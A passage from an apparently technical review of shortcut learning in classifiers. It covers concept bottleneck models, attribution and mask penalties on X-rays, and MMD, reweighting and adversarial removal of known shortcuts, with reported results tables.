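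| Change to the concept values | Missed cases fixed | Caught cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the 20 chosen concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raise the chosen concepts to high values seen in caught cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Set 20 random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Editing the chosen concepts worked no better than editing random ones. Edits to the concept layer changed many answers, but apparently not because of what the concepts meant. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues built the library from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. A library made for clinical decisions might have contained better concepts to correct. The researchers also classified the model's free-text answers by keyword search, so some of the changes may reflect different wording more than different judgement.

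## Supervising which part of the input counts as evidence

A bottleneck makes a network compute its answer from named concepts, but it does not control which part of the input the network uses to predict each concept. A network can predict "red wing" correctly from the pixels of a bird's head if birds with that head always have red wings. Designers have tried to prevent this by marking the part of each input that counts as evidence and penalising the network for using the rest. This has worked when the shortcut and the evidence occupied different pixels. On chest X-rays the results were much less consistent, and networks with better-looking attribution maps did not reliably make better predictions.

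### Concepts read from the wrong place

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* examined attribution maps for individual concepts in bottleneck models trained on the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, although the models had predicted that concept correctly in the images shown. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. The paper cautions that existing attribution methods may not suit bottleneck models, so these maps are only suggestive evidence.

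Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same question by changing the images. A model respects locality if its prediction of a concept depends only on the concept's local region, the smallest part of the input that determines the concept. They blacked out either that region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how much the predicted probability of the original concept changed.

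| Images | Bottleneck | Own region masked | Another region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the birds, hiding the tail affected the "tail colour" prediction hardly more than hiding some other part did. The probabilistic version also barely responded on the birds when the relevant region was hidden, although its results in the last column look better.

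The artificial images contained triangles and squares, and one shape gave no clue to the next. The standard model passed the masking test on these images. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside a concept's region, they could move the prediction by at least 0.4 on average in every model, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer models. Deeper models were more vulnerable even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Penalising large weights and training on such altered images did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy. These alterations can be unlike anything the model would receive in use, so the masking results are better evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs.

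Much of the failure probably comes from giving every bird of a species the same labels. Any part of the bird that reveals the species therefore also predicts "leg colour", and the label stays the same even when the picture doesn't show the legs.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) argue that concept bottleneck models can learn to rely on the right parts of the input if the concept labels are accurate and the concepts occur in varied combinations. They trained models on 10,000 images of three playing cards to predict the poker hand, using the cards as concepts. When the cards varied freely, about 70% to 80% of the positive attribution for most concepts fell on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards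 would give.

They then used only six fixed hands. The two and the four of hearts now always appeared together, so training did not require the network to distinguish them. For most concepts, little of the attribution fell on the right card. The few exceptions included the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands. The models still predicted 99.99% of the concepts correctly, slightly more than with freely varying cards.

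The pattern was similar but weaker on chest X-rays. Models trained on varied combinations of findings produced distinct maps for different findings, while models trained on a few fixed combinations highlighted much the same area for every finding. Even with varied combinations, at best just under 40% of positive attribution fell inside radiologists' outlines.

The card experiment is good evidence that concepts which always occur together cause the problem. The evidence on label accuracy is weaker, because all the card labels were correct and the X-rays differed from the cards in many other ways. Raman and colleagues also found that bottlenecks trained on more varied combinations of concepts gave more consistent predictions for images that shared a concept. They prove that if enough other concepts nearly determine a concept's value, a model can predict that value with low error without using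 the concept's own region. The concept loss is then low whichever region the model uses, so another loss term has to favour the right one.

### Penalising influence from outside the region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added such a term. It uses the input gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Their loss is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

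The index n runs over training examples, k over classes and d over pixels or other inputs. The first term is the usual classification loss, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The middle term penalises the model whenever a small change to an input marked as irrelevant would change its output. The annotation A_nd is 1 if someone has marked input d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

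The penalty does not require relevant pixels to have large gradients, because a confident model can have small gradients everywhere. Designers can annotate only some of the examples, since unannotated examples add nothing to the penalty. Choosing the penalty's weight, λ₁, is harder. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, validation accuracy may favour a model that still uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the classification loss and the penalty are of similar size.

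Their clearest success was on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network reached about 96% on the test images, matching its accuracy when trained and tested on plain digits.

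In another test, tiny coloured images could be classified perfectly by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, which took about 1,000 annotated examples, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Penalising reliance on everything except the corners reduced the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100.

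These conditions were favourable because the annotators knew exactly which pixels held the shortcut, and the intended feature lay elsewhere and was enough for an accurate answer. More than one rule already fitted the data well, so the penalty only had to determine which one the model learned.

When no one knows the shortcut, Ross and colleagues propose training a model, marking the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and training another. Repeating this produces a series of models that use different evidence. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as a network trained on plain digits. The method needs no masks in advance, but it penalises useful features as readily as shortcuts, so an expert still has to choose the right model from the series.

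Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a measure of how much a whole region contributes. Their method splits the network's output into β, the part due to a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the rest. It does this layer by layer, so that the two always add up to the output. The penalty is

λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ,S) − target|

where S is a region of example i and the target is the contribution that the designers want it to have, usually zero. This measure can include interactions between pixels, and it avoids the expensive step of computing the gradient of a gradient.

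They applied it to a collection of skin cancer images in which about half of the harmless growths, but none of the cancers, had a coloured patch beside them. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to outline them by hand. However, the program looked for regions unlike typical white skin, so it might mark the wrong regions on darker skin.

| Training | AUROC, images without patches | AUROC, all images |
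|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after removing images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Region penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The region penalty did best, but it was only about 0.01 better than removing the images with patches, which needs no new loss. The comparison with the gradient penalty is not quite fair, because that method used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train it in small batches with little tuning. Neither test set contains a cancer with a patch, so the scores do not measure how much a patch would lower the network's estimate for a patient who has cancer.

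### Masks on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) report the most informative test on medical images in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They asked whether training with masks makes networks generalise better, and whether the networks that do also have better-placed attribution. They expected the same answer to both questions.

They compared ordinary training with five ways of using a mask:

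- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores outside the mask.
- ActDiff, which shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the distance between the network's representations of the shuffled and the original image, ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖.
- An adversarial version of the same idea, in which a second network tries to tell the two representations apart and the encoder learns to prevent it.
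- Ordinary training on the shuffled images alone.

The researchers tested all the networks on complete images. To score the attribution maps, they selected as many of the most influential pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area the two covered. This overlap score is 0 when the two share no pixels and 1 when they match exactly.

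In the artificial images, the task was to count crosses, and a square in one corner revealed the answer. As expected, the ordinary network's AUROC fell to 0 when the square was in the wrong corner at test time, and the mask methods stopped networks from relying on the square, although training was unstable with the two gradient penalties. Networks with better-placed attribution generally scored higher. But a network trained on shuffled images also did well, even though its attribution maps still highlighted the square.

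They then built two harder tests from real X-rays. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from a Spanish collection and from the NIH. In training, 90% of the positive cases came from Spain, and in testing 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where earlier work had found traces of the hospital. In the second, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient, either front to back or back to front. They also reversed this association for testing, and used radiologists' boxes around the signs of pneumonia as masks. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with overlap measured by integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one.

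| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the overlap but raised AUROC by no more than 0.05, the ordinary network's standard deviation across seeds. Training on shuffled images gave the highest average AUROC, but with much less overlap and more variation between seeds.

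On pneumonia, the ordinary network ranked patients worse than chance because it followed the reversed shortcut. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, so it must have weakened the shortcut's effect considerably, but its overlap with the radiologists' boxes fell. GradMask slightly improved the overlap but performed only at chance. Across all seeds, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUROC on either set of real images.

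Training with the masks could also lower performance. When the researchers removed the association between disease and hospital or beam direction, ActDiff scored 0.63 on the heart task and 0.60 on pneumonia, while ordinary training scored 0.93 and 0.76. GradMask scored almost as well as ordinary training, but it had also been less effective against the pneumonia shortcut.

The researchers also used validation images with the same reversed association as the test images to choose each method's settings and when to stop training. Designers who don't know how the shortcut will change have no such images, so they will probably see smaller gains. The training sets were small too (5,542 and 2,696 images), and the shifts were extreme. The results therefore show that a mask can change what a model relies on without improving the attribution map, but not that reliance and map quality are unrelated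 in general.

### How a shortcut survives the penalty

A network can satisfy a gradient penalty by making its response to the shortcut flat around the values that occur in training. Suppose a marked pixel s is −1 for one label and +1 for the other, and the network computes the score

z = 4 tanh(10s)

which it turns into a probability by the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Changing the pixel from −1 to +1 moves the score from −4 to 4 and the probability from 2% to 98%, so the network relies on the pixel completely. But almost all of this change happens near s = 0, where there are no training examples. At s = −1 and s = +1 the slope is about 0.0000003, and even with λ₁ = 1,000 the squared gradient adds practically nothing to the loss. Setting the pixel to 0 would expose the shortcut at once, because the probability would move to 50%.

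Other attribution methods have different limitations. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) studied classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Each training sentence came with a set of words that justified its label, and an extra loss pushed the model's attribution towards these words. In one version, the attribution was the attention in the last layer, the weights that determine how much each word position contributes there.

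By that measure, the training worked. The AUROC for picking out the justifying words rose from 0.36 to 0.79. But the AUROC stayed at about 0.58 when measured with two versions of DecompX, a method that traces influence through all the layers, and rose only from 0.59 to 0.65 with a third method. The results can differ because the earlier layers mix information between positions. By the last layer, the position of "wonderful" can carry information about any word in the sentence, so attending to it does not restrict what the model uses.

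Ferreira and colleagues could also change the other measures, but only when they forced the explanation loss to stay very low and used an attribution method that covers all the layers. When they combined attention across layers, the two DecompX scores rose to 0.77 and 0.81. However, the model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on familiar reviews and also fell on all four collections of reviews from elsewhere.

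The version with last-layer attention had slightly better average scores on those four collections, mainly because fewer of its 15 runs did badly. The improved attention maps may not explain the improved scores, since results from the other attribution methods suggest that the model was using much the same words as before. Those methods are also approximate, but agreement between several of them is better evidence than attention, which training directly optimised.

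Even a perfect measure of influence could not remove a shortcut inside the marked region. For example, the direction of the X-ray beam changes how large the heart appears and how the lungs look. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital from most regions of an image, so a circle around the chest would still contain many clues to the hospital. Viviano and colleagues suggest that shortcuts inside the marked region are a likely reason for their results.

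### Random concepts and newer bottlenecks

Recent bottlenecks often avoid the need for human labels by adding a concept layer to an already trained network and taking the concept labels from a separate image collection or a vision-language model. Designers usually judge the result by its accuracy on the main task, but Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. They replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's internal values. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random ones.

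A small example shows why. Suppose the internal state consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless "concepts" are c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. The head can recover the original numbers as

a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7

and then compute whatever answer an ordinary network would have given, including one based on a shortcut. The same reconstruction works for longer lists if the internal states vary in only m independent directions and there are at least m random concepts.

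To check the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. They compared each model's learned head with a head that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into one of 36 answers. If the concepts are right, both heads should work.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned head | Accuracy, correct rule |
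|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned head was almost always right, even when the correct rule did hardly better than guessing. Concept labels also don't have to be entirely accurate, since wrong labels did little harm in the row with random errors, where they averaged out. Errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. If a labelling model marks a boat wherever there is water, for example, the concept layer learns to detect water. The object detector was trained on natural photographs, so it may do better on those than on these simple shapes.

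*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on three datasets. Labels from vision-language models could differ considerably from expert labels, and models often gave correct answers using poor concepts. Concept accuracy was also not strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality, such as whether each concept was separate from the rest.

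Other designers have built location into the bottleneck itself. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, added a layer that computes a map for each concept from the features at each position in the image. The model combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to get its concept scores. Its loss is

L = L_class + λ_ca L_concept + λ_e L_entropy

where the entropy term favours concise maps over diffuse ones. An optional fourth term keeps the concepts of different classes distinct. Training requires concept labels but no masks, which makes the method cheaper than supervising each region.

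On a dataset of everyday objects, the model predicted 90.2% of the concepts correctly, against 85.7% for CSS, the best earlier bottleneck model in the comparison. The results for locating the concepts were mixed. The model's maps overlapped slightly less with outlines drawn by people (16.2% against 17.1%), but a larger share of the highlighted area lay inside those outlines (44.6% against 39.3%). The maps for CSS came from a separate attribution method, which may account for part of the difference.

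Corrections are better evidence that the concepts had improved. On the bird photographs, they reduced SL-CBM's errors but increased those of the two earlier bottlenecks. But corrections test how the head uses the concepts, not where the network found them. The summary of the whole image still contributes to every concept score, and in the transformer that Zhang and colleagues used for the everyday objects, the features at one position already contain information from the others. A "wing colour" score could therefore depend on the background even if its map neatly covers the wing.

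## Penalising a known shortcut

A mask cannot separate a shortcut from the evidence when both affect the same pixels, as a patient's sex and pneumonia do on a chest X-ray. But if the shortcut is labelled in the training data, designers can use that label to train the network not to rely on it, and the label is needed only during training. The obvious approach is to penalise any trace of the shortcut in the shared representation. On its own, this penalty can also suppress the intended feature, and it works much better on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

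### Ways to use the label

Gradient reversal adds a head that predicts the shortcut from the shared representation. The head trains normally, so it keeps improving at finding the shortcut. But a layer between the head and the encoder multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back. In multitask learning, the push on the shared representation was e_main v + λ e_aux u. Here it becomes

e_main v − λ e_aux u

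so the encoder learns to remove whatever the head was using. If this succeeds, the head can only guess.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the representations directly, without a second head. It measures how far apart two sets of representations are:

MMD² = average k(φ₀, φ₀′) + average k(φ₁, φ₁′) − 2 × average k(φ₀, φ₁)

Here φ₀ and φ₀′ are representations of images with one value of the shortcut, such as a sand background, and φ₁ and φ₁′ are representations of images with the other, such as grass. The function k measures similarity, which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose each representation is a single number and k = e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two representations. If every sand image is represented by 0 and every grass image by 1, then MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2e^(−1) ≈ 1.26. If half the images on each background are represented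 by 0 and half by 1, MMD² is zero. Designers add α × MMD² to the main loss, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Reweighting adds no new term. It multiplies each example's loss by

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

where y is the label, v is the value of the shortcut and P is the share of the training data. Rare combinations, such as cows on sand, count more, until label and shortcut are independent in the weighted data.

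Group DRO also changes how much each example counts in the main loss. It divides the training data into groups by label and shortcut, then minimises the loss of the group whose average is currently highest. A network that relies on grass to recognise cows does badly on cows on sand, so that group dominates training until its loss falls. Both methods change what the main head learns, whereas gradient reversal and MMD act on the encoder.

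### When a penalty suppresses the intended feature

In the earlier example, the network's intended feature matches the label in 90% of training cases and the shortcut matches it in 95%. The two features agree in 86% of cases, so a representation that contains only the intended feature predicts the shortcut with 86% accuracy. A penalty on traces of the shortcut therefore penalises that representation too.

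If the penalty is strong enough to make the representation fully independent of the shortcut, the network's answers match the shortcut only half the time. Since the label differs from the shortcut in 5% of cases, the answers can be right at most 55% of the time, even if the intended feature always matches the label. If the intended feature matches the label 90% of the time, the limit is about 54%.

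A network can reach this limit only by using the shortcut as evidence for the opposite answer. The intended feature indicates "yes" in 86% of cases where the shortcut does, and in 14% of the others. To output "yes" equally often in both groups, the network has to go against the intended feature in many cases where the two features agree, so its earlier layers must detect the shortcut. One such network always outputs "yes" when only the intended feature indicates "yes", but does so just 58% of the time when both features do. No probe could find the shortcut in its final representation, yet changing the shortcut in the input would change many of its answers.

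The table compares the most accurate network under each kind of training as the shortcut's match with the label changes.

| Training | Shortcut matches 95% (as in training) | Shortcut matches 50% | Shortcut matches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Full independence from the shortcut, no reweighting | 54% | 73% | 92% |
| Reweighting | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column shows that tests that reverse the association can mislead. An overcorrected network can score very well on them because it has learned to predict the opposite of what the shortcut suggests.

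Reweighting avoids the problem by giving cases where the shortcut matches the label a weight of 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53 and all other cases a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10. The shortcut then matches the label in half of the weighted data, so the best main head gives it a coefficient of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and relies on the intended feature. The two features also agree in only half of the weighted data, so penalising the shortcut no longer conflicts with using the intended feature.

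This weighting makes averages noisier. Each mismatched case counts 19 times as much as a matched one, so an average over 1,000 weighted examples is about as precise as one over 190 equally weighted examples. When there are too few data to rule out networks that use the shortcut, a penalty can help rule them out.

### Combining the penalty with weights

Makar and colleagues combine the two, applying the weights to both the main loss and the MMD. Their theory rests on four assumptions:

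- Label and shortcut are correlated, but neither causes the other. The correlation might come from where someone took the picture, for instance.
- The label affects the image only through certain features, and a network can recover those features exactly from the image.
- Every combination of label and shortcut occurs in the training data. The early COVID-19 datasets break this condition, because source and disease always matched.
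- Between training and use, only the frequency of the shortcut within each class changes.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the best predictor on balanced data uses only the features that the label affects, and that its loss stays the same under any such shift. With unlimited data, reweighting alone would therefore be enough. With limited data, the penalty provides a guarantee that if the MMD on balanced data is at most τ, the loss after a shift exceeds the balanced loss by less than 2τ. This guarantee requires some technical conditions, chiefly that the representation determines the label. In principle, the penalty does not reduce accuracy on balanced data, because the best predictor already has an MMD of zero there.

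For linear models, they also show that the penalty reduces overfitting. Let Δ be the average difference between images with the two values of the shortcut. The penalty limits the model's weight along Δ to τ/‖Δ‖. An upper bound on the complexity of the models that training can choose from then changes from

A √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n to (A B∥ + τ B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n

where A limits the size of the weights, n is the number of examples, B⊥ is the largest extent of the images along Δ, and B∥ is their largest extent in all other directions. With A = 1, B∥ = 3, B⊥ = 4 and τ = 0, the bound falls from 5/√n to 3/√n, so 36% as many examples give the same bound. The saving is largest when the shortcut takes up much of the image, as a background does. Deep networks may save more or less than this.

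They also prove that the 55% problem holds more generally. On unbalanced data, the best predictor has an MMD above zero, so an unweighted penalty that pushes the MMD low enough rules out that predictor.

Makar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land. In training, 90% of the birds had the matching background. Over 20 simulations, the weighted penalty did best, especially when the test data differed most from the training data. The network trained with an unweighted penalty was fairly stable but inaccurate. The weighted penalty also beat ordinary training when bird and background were uncorrelated from the start, as the complexity bound suggests. That advantage disappeared with noisier background photographs, in which water and land were often hard to tell apart.

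The penalty can overfit too, because a network can make the representations match on the training images but not on new ones. The researchers therefore discarded every model whose MMD on validation data was significantly above zero, then chose the most accurate of the rest. This made the results more robust than choosing by accuracy alone.

They also tried applying the penalty separately within each class. In the 90% and 95% example, this would avoid the conflict without any weights, since the two features are independent within each class. But it splits the data into small groups. In a batch of 16 images with 10% positives, the penalty for the positive class would be computed from about two images.

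The second task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The researchers removed women without pneumonia from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test, sex and pneumonia were unrelated. The table gives average AUROC over five simulations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | With shift | Without shift |
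|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty and reweighting | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| MMD penalty within each class | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| MMD penalty, no reweighting | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Reweighting alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Standard training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |

The combination beat either part alone under the shift, and the unweighted penalty lost accuracy on unshifted data, as the theory predicts. The comparison with standard training is less clear, because standard training scored far below reweighting on unshifted data and varied a lot between runs. A network that is free to use the shortcut should do well on that data, so some of those runs may have trained badly.

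Even the combined method's AUROC fell by 0.10 when the association disappeared. AUROC does not depend on how common pneumonia is, so a network that ignored sex should have scored about the same on both tests. The network probably still relied on sex to some extent, and Makar and colleagues acknowledge that a similar reliance remained in the bird experiment.

### A comparison from 2026

Müller and Berens (2026) compared a wider range of penalties in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was again sex, which matched the label in 95% of training images. Most of their networks split the representation into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting sex, and an extra loss penalised dependence between them. The networks trained with gradient reversal used a single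 representation for both predictions. For rebalancing, they repeated images with rare combinations of label and sex until the two were less correlated, which has the same purpose as reweighting.

The table gives AUROC for the disease on two test sets. The last column gives a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting sex from the part of the representation meant for the disease. Guessing would give 50%.

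| Training | AUROC, no association | AUROC, association reversed | Sex predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
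| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% |

Penalising distance correlation, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, hardly helped unless the researchers also rebalanced the data. Even then, the combination did no better than rebalancing alone, since the difference in scores was much smaller than the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on eye scans with an artificial shortcut, where it scored 0.98 on the reversed test and rebalancing alone scored 0.90, though rebalancing alone also varied much more between runs.

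The mutual information penalty worked well without rebalancing, so it is an exception to the argument against unweighted penalties. Its extra network estimates only a lower bound on the dependence between the two parts, so training may never have enforced full independence. Its AUROC was also high when there was no association, so the model was not simply predicting the opposite of what the shortcut suggested.

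The poor results for MMD do not count against Makar and colleagues' method, which uses MMD to compare representations of men with representations of women. Müller and Berens instead used it to compare the disease part of the representation with the sex part. Their penalty is zero whenever the two parts have the same distribution, even if they are exact copies of each other, so it does not enforce independence.

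Rebalancing alone nearly matched the best scores, even though sex could still be predicted from the model's representation with 67% accuracy. So reducing reliance on sex did not require removing it from the representation. The strength of the association between the shortcut and the label also matters when choosing a method. On handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, no method helped substantially until the association reached about 85%, but at 98% the best ones raised AUROC by 25 to 30 points.

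### What removal leaves behind

When a gradient-reversal head's accuracy falls to chance, designers may wrongly conclude that the encoder no longer holds the information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding whether the language suggested a Black or a white writer. The reversed head's accuracy fell to 49.0%. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets, it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. Without gradient reversal the figure was 64.5%, so training had removed only part of the information.

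At each step, an encoder trains only against the current head, which is still learning. This may be why a new classifier can recover more. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger heads, larger values of λ and several heads at once. Five heads reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but ten prevented the network from learning the main task. No setting worked best for every task or removed all the targeted information.

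These results concern encoding, so they do not show that the sentiment predictions depended on the author's group. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, also studied reliance and found a more serious problem. A probe for the shortcut may use the intended feature, even when it could predict the shortcut perfectly without that feature.

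This can happen because training often produces the classifier with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose a representation has a shortcut feature s and an intended feature m. The examples with the shortcut lie at (s, m) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only s separates them with a margin of 1. A probe that uses s + m has a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so training would tend to produce the second probe.

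Deleting the probe's direction then replaces m with (m − s)/2, so a main head that used only the intended feature now also responds to the shortcut. For an input at (3, 1), the value it reads changes from 1 to −1, which reverses its answer.

Kumar and colleagues tested repeated deletion on classifiers that they had trained not to use the shortcut, so a good method should have left them unchanged. On artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50%. Stopping early did not solve this. In one case, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing the shortcut moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any deletion. These results also weaken the evidence from amnesic probing, the earlier method that deletes a property from BERT and measures the loss in accuracy. Accuracy can fall because the deletion damaged other features, even if the model never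 used the property.

Gradient reversal had similar failures. To measure reliance, Kumar and colleagues compared accuracy on the cases where the shortcut misleads:

ψ = |1 − accuracy of the model / accuracy of a model trained without the shortcut|

On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task where words such as "never" and "nobody" were the shortcut, adversarial training lowered this score but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on three other datasets, and it made a classifier that had not used the shortcut start using it. The adversarial head's accuracy also did not reliably show whether the shortcut had been removed. In the 90% and 95% example, a head that predicts the shortcut with 86% accuracy might be using only the intended feature, or the representation might still contain the shortcut. The proofs assume a fixed encoder followed by linear layers, but the experiments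 did not.

### From one hospital to another

Designers usually have shortcut labels only from the hospitals that supplied their training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether improvements made at one hospital carry over to others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, sex and race. The training methods included resampling, Group DRO and two versions of adversarial removal. They then tested the models on images from five other collections.

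They measured the gap between groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment, such as missing a disease. In ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart, this gap was about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap on the Boston data while keeping overall AUROC similar. But smaller gaps sometimes came with worse calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities matched the true rates less well in some groups than in others.

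Overall accuracy carried over well to the other collections, but equal treatment of patient groups did not. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between the gap between groups in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from clearly negative to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three, so choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was a poor way to get a small gap elsewhere.

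Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the patient's group worked better on average. Adversarial removal also gave the smallest average gap between groups on new data, even though it rarely removes all the group information. This is some evidence for reducing encoding, but the gap measures reliance only indirectly. For example, one model trained at Stanford wrongly labelled sick men and women there as healthy equally often. In Boston, the same model's error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the new gap came from how the Boston data affected each group.

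Yang and colleagues also point out that some patient characteristics cause disease, as sex does for breast cancer. Makar and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case, and removing all reliance on such a characteristic would make the diagnosis worse. Yang and colleagues suggest matching the model's reliance on the characteristic to its true causal effect, which designers would first have to estimate. Where race is associated with disease through living conditions, the effect may differ between places and change over time. The people who deploy a model then have to decide whether it should use race as a stand-in for those conditions.

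### Shortcuts without labels

When the shortcut has no labels, designers can try to infer them. *MiMu* (2025) describes methods that first train a model likely to use the shortcut, then train a second model that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. In the 90% and 95% example, this would give extra weight to exactly the right examples, because an ordinary network's mistakes are the 5% of cases where the shortcut fails. It would not work if the shortcut always matched the label, since there would be no such mistakes. Mislabelled or difficult examples would also get extra weight.

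Another approach is to look for the shortcut in the image. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) placed a small editing network in front of the classifier and trained this network to make the classifier fail. A penalty kept the edited area small, so the easiest target was a small, highly predictive mark. They trained on images with added shortcuts and tested on clean ones.

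| Added shortcut | Accuracy without editing | Accuracy with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Small logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

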